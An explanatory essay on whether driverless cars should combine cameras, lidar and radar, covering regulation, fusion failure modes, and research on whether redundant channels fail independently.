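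Thirumalai offered more relevant evidence. He told Axios that, when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. Removing a component to see what changes is a standard test in machine learning. But Axios printed no numbers, and better visibility does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. A system designed around three kinds of sensor may also do badly without one only because its engineers never optimised it to work with fewer.

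A controlled comparison would train two versions of the software with equal effort, each for its own set of sensors, and run both on the same roads in the same weather. Waymo has offered no such comparison with a rival's system, though it has the recordings and the simulator to attempt one with its own. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favor the company because of its head start, and concludes that Waymo's experience strengthens its argument but doesn't settle the debate.

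### Who agrees and who dissents

Most companies that operate or are developing driverless cars have chosen to use several types of sensor. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, combines cameras, lidar and radar, according to the Russian article *Нью-Джерси может запретить работу беспилотников Tesla из-за требований к сенсорам* (2026). Motional, a robotaxi company controlled by Hyundai, does the same. In *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech*, DeMattia adds the autonomous-driving company Nuro to these examples and reports that the carmakers Rivian and Lucid are adding lidar.

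Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, makes nearly the same distinction as Dolgov. It sells a mainly camera-based system for cars with an attentive driver, but adds radar and lidar for driverless ones. It has argued that a camera system and a separate radar-and-lidar system would each need far less testing than a single combined one. This assumes that the two systems seldom fail together.

In China, Li Auto, Xiaomi and BYD sell cars with lidar. XPeng used to fit it too, but has moved entirely to what Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026) calls a "pure-vision" system, and has repeatedly denied rumours that it will bring lidar back. XPeng and Tesla are the main companies rejecting lidar. Axios lists Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi with Tesla as developers of end-to-end systems, but that term describes the software, and Waabi's self-driving lorries carry lidar.

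The claim that sensible systems always combine many signals is true if a signal can be a video frame, a speed reading or a map entry, since even Tesla combines those. If "many signals" means several modalities, the claim describes a large majority of systems, with two notable exceptions. Dismissing those exceptions as not sensible would make the claim true by definition, so no evidence could count against it.

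Fleet sizes give some support to the majority view that a system should combine sensors. In July 2026 Tesla had 42 driverless robotaxis on public roads in Texas, while Waymo had authorisation for 577 there and ran several thousand more elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*. Waymo also started years earlier, so sensors are only one possible reason for the gap.

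Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has defended a more careful version of this argument. In remarks quoted by The Next Web, he said a car needs lidar to run "24/7 across the majority of public roads in New Jersey today". He accepts that cameras may become good enough in future. His claim is also consistent with a camera-only service that runs by day, in good weather, on selected roads.

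### What the law requires

As of November 2026, the main international, Chinese and American rules leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. On 24 June, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to IAA Mobility, a motor-industry trade fair, the system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

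CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) calls the UN rules "strictly technology-neutral" and expects them to take effect around the end of 2026 or early 2027. CLEPA represents Europe's automotive suppliers, whose experts helped draft the rules. Some of its members sell radar and lidar and would profit from a rule requiring them, so CLEPA has little reason to overstate the rules' neutrality.

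In China, a video posted on 19 June 2026 claimed that a coming national standard would require radar on cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person, and lidar on cars that need no driver within set areas. Yu Tao, a vice president of XPeng, called this "fake news", and Gasgoo checked the draft and agreed with him. The draft did require the system to cover nine metres to either side of the vehicle, detect objects further ahead at higher speeds, and compensate when conditions degrade its sensing. It also required redundancy in steering, braking, power and control, which the video's maker apparently confused with redundancy in sensors.

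The final standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. The ministry says the standard requires a system to match a competent and attentive driver, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The companies that drafted it included both XPeng and several makers that fit lidar.

The United States has no federal rule on whether a vehicle may act on a single perception signal. In a national strategy published on 3 September, the Department of Transportation promised a first step towards performance standards but created no binding duties, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* summarises the state's new rules for driverless vehicles, which cover areas such as permits, remote staff and emergency services.

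Two pending state bills would go further. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would set up a three-year trial of driverless vehicles and require each to have "a camera system and two distinct sensing modalities" able to detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11500* (2026) would allow driverless cars in Albany and Rensselaer counties until July 2028. Its definition of a fully autonomous vehicle includes a similar requirement, so a camera-only car would not qualify. In November the New Jersey bill was still with the Senate's budget committee, where it had been since May, according to Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types*.

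Tesla's *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* asks the company's customers to oppose the New Jersey bill and calls for a "technology-neutral" law based on outcomes. The principle is reasonable, since a rule about equipment can exclude a safe car and admit a dangerous one. But outcomes are hard to measure in advance. The bill asks for 50,000 miles of testing on the state's roads with a person in the driver's seat, while American drivers have roughly one fatal crash in every 100 million miles. A test of that length provides almost no evidence about the rate of fatal crashes, so legislators have some reason to consider the equipment as well.

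The proposed requirement is also narrow. The extra sensors only have to help the car avoid obstacles until it reaches a safe stop. The New Jersey bill doesn't define "sensing modality", so it's unclear whether a thermal camera or ultrasonic sensors would count. Both bills are about obstacles and failed cameras, so neither would require a second way to read a stop sign.

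## The case that combined systems have failures of their own

The New Jersey and New York bills specify which sensors a driverless car must carry, but the car also needs software to combine their data. Supporters of the third position in the dispute argue that using many signals is not enough to show that a system is safe, because the outcome depends on how well the software combines them. They do not claim that one signal is better than several. Engineers find this software harder to inspect than a sensor, and researchers have studied it less.

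Khan and colleagues call the fusion logic "a new dependency", which an attacker can turn into a point of failure. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 500 papers about robots, vehicles and the AI models inside them, and listed the fragility of combined perception among the field's overlooked problems. They also argue that each capability added to a machine brings new vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but having more ways to fail doesn't necessarily mean a machine will fail more often.

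### Five kinds of failure

Most of these failures can also occur in a camera-only car, so the position is not an argument for removing lidar and radar.

| Failure | On the road | Does a camera-only car avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| All signals fail together | Wet snow covers the cameras, the lidar and the radar within a few minutes | No, the snow covers its cameras too |
| Arbitration picks the wrong signal | Lidar detects a white trailer across the road, the camera software takes it for sky, and the car follows the cameras | Only in part, since cameras can disagree with each other or with the map |
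| Training makes one modality dominate | A network trained mostly in clear weather ignores the radar echo of a stopped car in fog | Yes, but it has no radar echo to use |
| Tracking, memory or timing goes wrong | A cyclist passes behind a parked van, and the software forgets her before she reappears | No |
| Perception is right but the action is wrong | The car detects deep water across its lane, slows down and drives in | No |

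A common-cause failure is one event or design flaw that makes several supposedly separate signals fail together. The cause can lie outside the car. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that a major power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put traffic lights out of action, and that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. Their sensors were presumably working, but every robotaxi in the affected area lost the traffic lights at the same time, and many responded in the same unhelpful way because they ran much the same software.

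One modality dominates because of how networks learn. Suppose a network is being trained to decide whether there is a stopped car ahead. With the usual training method, the size of each correction depends on the gap between 1 and the probability the network gave to the right answer. At the start that probability may be 0.5, so the gap is also 0.5. If the camera data alone soon raise the probability to 0.99 in clear weather, the gap shrinks to 0.01. The radar part of the network then receives corrections about one fiftieth as large, and it may never learn much.

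An average test score can hide failures in rare conditions. If 9,900 of 10,000 test scenes are clear and the network gets them all right, it can fail in half of the 100 foggy ones and still score 99.5%. Engineers can test foggy scenes separately and train the network on more of them, but first they have to suspect the problem.

Timing errors can occur even in good weather. When two cars approach each other at 25 metres per second each, the gap between them closes by five metres in a tenth of a second. If the radar data are a tenth of a second older than the camera data and the software doesn't correct for this, the two sensors will place the oncoming car five metres apart, which is more than the length of most cars. The software may record two cars, or discard both detections because they don't match. Engineers timestamp each measurement to prevent this, but the safeguard can fail if a clock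 is wrong. A different error contributed to Uber's fatal crash in 2018, when the software repeatedly discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

### When the car detects the hazard and still acts badly

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather, according to KSL's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis over risk of entering flooded roads*. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. So the software could detect the water and still respond wrongly. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026).

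Remote support lets a car act on a person's answer as well as its own sensors. On 12 January 2026 an unoccupied Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was loading pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus without a crash while the stop arms were still out.

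The car evidently requested help because its perception was uncertain, but its first action was correct. The procedure then let one mistaken answer from a person 1,000 miles away override that safe decision. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. Similarly, in Cruise's 2023 crash in San Francisco, the car's response after the impact made the injury worse.

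A better camera or an extra lidar would not necessarily have helped in Austin. Waymo could have required a second opinion before a stopped car passed a possible school bus, but this would have caused longer delays when the bus was only parked. Such a procedure for staff involves the familiar trade-off between misses and false alarms.

### Why learned fusion is hard to inspect

When late fusion uses a written voting rule, an engineer can work out in advance which detections the car will ignore. She can also have the car log which sensor it overruled.

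A learned network has no written rule for combining its sensors. Its output lists the objects it detected, but not whether each detection depended more on the lidar or the camera. An engineer can delete one sensor's data and rerun the scene to see what changes, but the network may weight the sensors differently in the next scene.

Combining signals also creates many more cases to test. A single signal that can be sound, missing, late or wrong has four possible states, but four such signals can combine in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways, and every signal is sound in only one of these. An engineer can reason about dozens of combinations at once if a readable rule combines the signals, but with a trained network she has to test a sample and hope that the rest behave similarly.

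Waymo has a reasonable argument for accepting this. The company wrote in an August 2026 post that a few large models let the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant, and that the industry's older collections of specialised modules became unmaintainable at scale. Several hundred interacting written rules are hard to read even when each one is easy, and Tesla's engineers had similar trouble with their hand-written fusion code. Still, the industry has given up some advantages of modular designs. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* that companies then preferred these designs because engineers could more easily debug them, interpret them and build fixed safety rules into them, and that end-to-end systems were only for demonstrations.

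The vision-language model that supplies hints about unusual scenes makes inspection harder still. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own, so a faster network drives and uses the hints. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the hint conflicts with the traffic light, and training presumably determines how much each counts. The hint can also be out of date. Waymo doesn't publish the delay, but with a two-second delay, a car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 30 metres before the hint arrived, and the officer might by then be signalling it to stop. After a mistake, investigators would have to determine whether the language model misread the gesture, the hint came too late or the driving network gave it the wrong weight.

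Waymo addresses this by judging the driving itself, using an AI "critic" to look for bad driving in road recordings and in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. This can expose a failure even if nobody understands the network's internal weighting. But the critic has to detect the failure, and the simulator has to reproduce its cause, which is difficult when the cause is, for example, wet snow building up on three kinds of sensor at different rates.

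### What the 2026 review counted

The main evidence that researchers have neglected fusion comes from a survey by Khan and colleagues, published in April 2026. They started with 124 papers on attacks against vehicle perception and kept 48, all from 2019 to 2025. According to their table, 17 of these studies attacked cameras, 17 attacked lidar, seven attacked radar, and seven, or about 15%, attacked systems that fuse several signals. Only five of those last seven concern how a vehicle combines sensors to detect what is around it. The other two concern how it works out its own position.

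Sixteen of the 48 studies proposed fusion as a defence. Fourteen of these had attacked perception that relied on a single kind of sensor, so recommending a second kind was a natural response. Khan and colleagues object that this reliance on fusion is "often unverified", because the papers give no evidence that the recommended fusion would withstand the attack they demonstrated.

The survey gives the figure of 16 in both its text and its table, but the text describes these studies in two incompatible ways. It first describes them as relying on fusion to counter a single-sensor attack, which matches the table's column heading, and a few lines later as offering defences designed for threats to fusion itself. The text also puts the share of studies with no defence or only a narrow one at about 75%, but 16 out of 48 leaves 67%. It counts six fusion-level attacks, while the table lists seven attacks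 on fused systems, perhaps because an attacker can defeat a fused system by tampering with a single camera. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture. The survey also never counts how many of the 16 studies tested their proposed defence, which is a more serious gap because it means "mostly untested" is the surveyors' judgement rather than a measured result.

Shen and colleagues describe one such defence, which compared lidar detections with those from a pair of cameras. It detected attacks even when they targeted both sensors at once, but it was too slow to keep up with the sensors' frame rates.

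The survey also covers only deliberate attacks, so it cannot show that researchers have neglected how fusion performs in rain or with a broken sensor. It attributes the shortage partly to the precise synchronisation and expensive equipment needed to attack several sensors, and to manufacturers seldom sharing their fusion software. These obstacles hamper criminals as well as academics. The survey's own simulated attack on a fused system, for example, inserted false data directly and used no real lasers.

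### Perrow's argument about safety devices

The general argument is older than driverless cars. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He was interested in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot follow as they happen. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident that nobody could have predicted from its parts. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, and he accepted that they might be rare.

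A safety device adds another part to the system, so it can also contribute to such an accident. At Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, the builders added metal plates beneath the core as a late safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. At Three Mile Island, a valve that protected the system from excess pressure stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because a control-room light showed whether the valve was receiving power to open, not whether it was open.

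An invented example shows how this could happen in a car. One team of engineers writes a filter that deletes any detection made by only one type of sensor, to prevent needless braking. Another team adds a washer that keeps the lidar working in bad weather but interrupts it for a second. Each measure makes sense alone, but if the car has only cameras and lidar, no camera detection has a match while the washer runs, so the filter deletes every pedestrian for one second. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 15 metres in that time.

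Perrow's critics have a good case against the stronger version of his theory. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and leave little time to correct mistakes, and found remarkably few accidents. Other critics object that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes the theory hard to refute. Neither objection applies to the washer example, and someone still has to analyse how a new safeguard interacts with the old ones, even if most safeguards are worth having.

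### New failures may still be rare

Those who favour combining sensors can point out that most of the attack research used datasets or simulation. Khan and colleagues count only 15 of 48 studies with real-world tests, though their table seems to record real-world conditions for more than that. Shen and colleagues found that only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences they assessed had been tested for their effect on the whole vehicle's behaviour. In their own simulations of stop-sign attacks, the effect on the detector often differed from the effect on the vehicle. These findings are equally good reason not to assume either that a successful attack would cause crashes or that fusion works as a defence.

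A new kind of failure can also be much rarer than the one it replaces. If a camera-only car misses 100 of every 100,000 stopped lorries, and adding radar cuts this to ten but introduces a timing fault that causes five more misses, the total falls to 15. A third of those misses would come from a fault that the camera-only car could not have had. Investigators would be right to study them, but removing the radar in response would raise the total back to 100.

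For the same reason, a long list of possible failures is poor evidence of danger. Most of the 256 combinations might never occur on a road, and people also fail in ways that attract less attention because they are familiar. On that January morning in Austin, five other vehicles passed the stopped school bus, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Bloomberg's reporters that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, but Lung and Carlson quote no figures from him, and one morning's traffic is too little evidence to tell.

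These replies are strong against the claim that fusion makes cars less safe overall, but weaker against the narrower claim that fusion needs its own evidence. Showing that a new failure is rarer than the old one requires a rate for each, and nobody can calculate a rate for a failure without looking for it. Shared software also matters because one flaw can affect thousands of cars on the same day.

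Unfamiliar failures can also be hard to remove. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported on 9 November 2026 that NHTSA was investigating whether Waymo had fixed a defect that could make its cars pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping for it. The agency was investigating because most of the violations came after November 2025, when the company said every affected vehicle had the software repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, though schools were closed for the summer for part of that time.

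## Whether different signals fail independently

A carmaker that adds a second sensor expects dangerous errors to become much rarer, because both sensors would have to fail at once. The actual reduction depends on the rule for combining their signals and on how often the same events cause both to fail.

### Voting on whether something is there

Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of hazards and each raise a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, and that their errors are independent, meaning an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. If the car brakes when either detector fires, it misses only the hazards that both miss, which is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But it also brakes when either raises a false alarm, which happens in 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, of clear scenes. If it brakes only when both fire, it misses 1.99% of hazards and brakes falsely in 0.01% of clear scenes.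 With three such detectors and a majority vote, the car errs only when at least two detectors err. There are three possible pairs, so the rate of each kind of error is about 0.03%.

The table applies these rates to 100,000 scenes, of which 100 contain a real hazard.

| Rule for braking | Hazards missed, out of 100 | False alarms in 99,900 clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1 | 999 |
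| Either of two fires | 0.01 | 1,988 |
| Both of two fire | 1.99 | 10 |
| Two of three fire | 0.03 | 30 |

The road is clear far more often than it is dangerous, so passengers mostly notice the false alarms. Needless braking can also cause crashes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) warns that braking hard at speed for a "ghost" object may be dangerous when another car is close behind. A designer who looks at the right-hand column will want the detectors to agree before the car brakes.

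A system that brakes only when both detectors fire misses twice as many hazards as one detector alone. Adding radar to a camera-only car under this rule therefore makes the car worse at detecting hazards. One compromise is to brake gently when one detector fires and hard when both do. This limits the harm from both false alarms and missed hazards, but it fails when the car needs full braking immediately and only one detector has fired.

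A majority vote avoids much of this trade-off. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends one because it reduces both missed objects and emergency stops for objects that don't exist. In its design, each sensor channel computes its own safety constraint, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more of these constraints. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in some motorway traffic but can hand control back to the driver, uses a slightly more complicated version.

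A majority vote needs detectors that measure the same thing and report it in the same form, and different kinds of sensor often don't. One may place a cyclist 30 centimetres to the left of where another does, although either position would be accurate enough for the planner. *The Safety Shell* (2023) warns that in designs resembling a majority vote, many such harmless differences can trigger the fallback and stop the car.

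### Averaging distances and rejecting bad readings

A vote can settle whether a lorry is ahead, but the planner also needs the lorry's distance. Engineers usually combine two measurements by averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one. In inverse-variance weighting, each sensor's weight is one divided by the square of its typical error. This gives the smallest expected squared error of any weighted average if the errors are independent, average zero and are as large as the engineers believe.

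Suppose the engineers assume that a lidar is accurate to within 0.1 metres and a camera to within 4 metres. If each reading is weighted by the inverse square of its error, the lidar's weight is 1/0.01, or 100, and the camera's is 1/16, or 0.0625. If the lidar reads 30 metres and the camera 34, the combined estimate is 30.0025 metres, almost exactly the lidar's reading, which is reasonable while the lidar is working.

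Suppose the lidar wrongly reads 60 metres, perhaps because its pulses passed through a sheet of glass and reflected off something behind it, while the camera correctly reads 30. The combined estimate is (100 × 60 + 0.0625 × 30) ÷ 100.0625, or 59.98 metres. The planner therefore receives a distance that is wrong by about 30 metres, but the formula gives its typical error as about 0.1 metres. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes just hard enough to stop in 60 metres, it will hit the object at about 14 metres per second.

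Software that assumes cameras' errors are independent will underestimate the error of their combined estimate when they share a fault. If four cameras each have a typical error of 4 metres and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 2 metres. But if glare shifts all four estimates by 4 metres in the same direction, the average is also off by 4 metres, while the software still reports a typical error of 2 metres.

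To guard against bad readings, engineers use outlier rejection, in which the software checks before averaging whether the readings are too far apart for ordinary error to explain. In the lidar example, the two sensors typically differ by about 4 metres, so a gap of 30 metres is 7.5 times the usual one, and a limit of three times would flag it. But the check shows only that the readings conflict, not which one is wrong. If the software then discards the reading from the less precise sensor, the camera, it plans for the lidar's 60 metres. A radar reading of 31 metres would show that the lidar was wrong, as would the software's own estimate from a tenth of a second earlier if it had placed the object 32 metres away.

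Smaller errors get past the limit. If the lidar had read 40 metres, the gap would have been only 2.5 times the usual one, and the combined estimate would have been 39.99 metres. A tighter limit would flag that error, but it would also reject more good readings. One of those might be the first detection of a child stepping out from behind a van, which matches nothing in earlier frames. The method also relies on most of the sensors being right. If one fault makes the lidar and the radar both read 60 metres, the software will reject the camera, which is the only correct sensor.

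### When one cause defeats both

Suppose two signals each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both signals fail together about once in a million uses. But if 5% of each signal's failures come from a cause that disables both, that cause alone produces five joint failures in 100,000 uses (0.05 × 0.001), about fifty times the rate for independent failures.

Better sensors reduce joint failures less when the signals share some causes of failure. If engineers make each signal ten times as reliable but 5% of its failures still come from shared causes, joint failures become ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if the signals failed independently. A third signal barely helps if the same cause disables it too. Removing half of the shared causes would roughly halve joint failures without adding a sensor.

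Two sensors can also fail together without a shared fault. Suppose one hour in 100 is foggy, and that a camera and a lidar each miss something in 10% of foggy hours but in only 0.01% of clear ones. Suppose also that, in either kind of weather, a miss by one sensor doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Each sensor then fails in about 0.11% of all hours, and multiplying those rates predicts about one joint failure in a million hours. The true number is about 100, because nearly all the failures happen in the foggy hours. If a company publishes only each sensor's overall failure rate, readers can't work out how often both fail together.

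*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, and "synergistic" faults that combine several causes. Some of these causes can affect more than one type of sensor. The review cites separate work on heat disturbing the calibration of lidar and of radar, so a hot day could make both slightly wrong. Ice has frozen several sensors on one aircraft at the same time, and an attacker can target several of a car's sensors.

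The team also released 94 software routines that add artificial faults to recordings from cameras, lidar and radar. Engineers can use them to test how a system responds when two sensors degrade together, but not to learn how often that happens on the road. The review found that earlier studies had paid little attention to such combined faults.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) draws on work by Cassel and colleagues to argue that engineers should judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors alone.

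### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known experiment on independence tested programs rather than sensors. From the late 1970s, some engineers hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which separate programmers each write a version of the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. The idea came from hardware, where parts tend to wear out independently. Software failures come from design mistakes rather than wear, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which describes a later NASA study, notes that the benefit of redundancy does not automatically carry over to software.

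Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million more cases and compared its results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

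Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Copying is an unlikely explanation, because every shared fault the researchers found in their early analysis involved programs from both universities. The students seem to have made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first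 failed in every case where the second did.

Voting still helped. By the researchers' later count, a single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while a majority vote among three failed in 0.004%, or 15 to 20 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed in roughly 0.0001% of cases. Someone who assumed independence would have been right to use the vote but would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about 40.

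Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the finding. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed no rigorous development process, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They suggested that a better process would have removed most of the shared faults before the programs entered use. They had found few identical faults in their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages.

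Knight and Leveson answered their critics around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They added that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. They found no evidence that their critics had tested independence. NASA had tested it with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the critics' own, and had again rejected independence.

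Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument. Their critics might have been right that a stricter process would reduce shared faults, but the critics had not measured this effect. The 1986 result showed that engineers should not assume that diverse programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson said that it applied to one small problem, and they never claimed that diverse programs were useless.

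Language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, which has made the question practical again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. Versions written by one model could well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

A car with several kinds of sensor has an advantage over the students' 27 programs because its channels receive different data, while the programs all worked from the same radar reflections. But the same company usually writes the software for all the sensors, often with the same definition of an obstacle. If the people labelling the training data never marked overturned lorries, for example, the camera network and the lidar network may both fail to recognise one.

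### Mobileye's two channels

In the driving debate, Mobileye has used independence most explicitly. In a 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company set a goal of no more than one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving. Testing a complete system against that goal would take more than a billion hours of data, which they compare to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

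"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes three subsystems, each based on a different technology, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Instead of full independence, the proof assumes that any two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together at most *c* times as often as chance would predict. If each subsystem misses dangers at a rate *p*, the vote misses them at a rate of at most 3*cp*². The same limit applies to false alarms, so the total error rate is at most 6*cp*². If *c* is 1, meeting the goal of one error per billion hours requires each subsystem to err no more than about once in 77,000 hours, hence the paper's estimate that around 100,000 hours of data are enough. If *c* is 100, each subsystem can err only about once in 775,000 hours.

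Mobileye's present design has two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. The company's *True Redundancy* claims that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel, while a system that fuses its sensors earlier would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update. In Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asks how likely they are to crash simultaneously. The comparison works for software bugs but less well for a cause that affects both phones, such as water filling the pocket they are in.

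*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a goal of one serious sensing failure in ten million hours, with two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the channels failed independently, they would fail together once in 100 million hours, so the goal allows joint failures ten times as often as chance predicts. To meet it, the channels can share no more than one in 1,000 of their failures. If they share 5%, the pair fails about once in 200,000 hours, which misses the goal by a factor of 50. Such a system might still be useful, since human drivers have an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours, according to the paper.

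The main dispute is whether the channels share so few failures. An article carried by MacSurfer questioned this assumption in an earlier version of Mobileye's calculation, which multiplied 30,000 hours by 30,000 to get roughly a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that radar and cameras have different weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they argue that it makes cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there, and they count these as separate kinds of mistake in their proof. They add that many false lidar detections would make the car drive slowly.

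The argument about radar and cameras is fairly convincing for weather, but the one about lidar is weaker because lidar can also miss a distant car in fog. Mobileye's second channel includes radar, which should help. None of this covers causes outside the sensors, such as a shared computer, a faulty clock or a mistake in the map, and the paper has no measurements of how often the subsystems fail together.

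Moving from three voters to two also brings back the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The two channels' miss rates multiply only if the car responds when either channel detects a danger, but then their false alarm rates add. If each channel raises a serious false alarm once in 10,000 hours, the car will brake hard unnecessarily about once in 5,000 hours. A majority vote among three channels reduces both kinds of error, but Mobileye's design as described has only two complete channels.

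Mobileye says that each channel senses "all elements of the environment" and builds a full model, unlike designs in which one sensor only fills gaps left by another. This claim is plausible for cars and pedestrians, but not for red traffic lights or the lettering on signs, because the second channel can't read those independently.

### Measuring how often errors coincide

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) examines the same idea with neural networks by measuring the correlation between two networks' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks always fail on the same images. When failures are rare, two networks with failure rate *p* and correlation *ρ* fail together at a rate of about *ρp* + *p*². The correlation therefore has nearly the same effect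 as the shared 5% in the earlier example.

When two networks learned to recognise handwritten letters from the same training images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Giving them separate training images reduced the correlation to about 0.58, while changing the design of one network made almost no difference. Training two networks to fail on different letters reduced it to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

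Giving each network a different view of the same object worked better. In a rough imitation of separate sensors, five networks each classified a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.1%, the product of their separate error rates.

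These were small networks working on toy images, and the researchers say that the results do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. Real sensors differ more than two views of a digit do, which should reduce the correlation, but all the sensors on a car face the same weather and unfamiliar objects. A correlation of 0.25 is therefore a poor estimate for a real vehicle, where it could be higher or lower. The experiment does show that separate inputs are not enough to make errors independent.

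The paper also calculated how correlation between subsystems' failures would affect a reduction in test data like Mobileye's. In its most favourable case, testing a perception system directly would need 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent subsystems would cut this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

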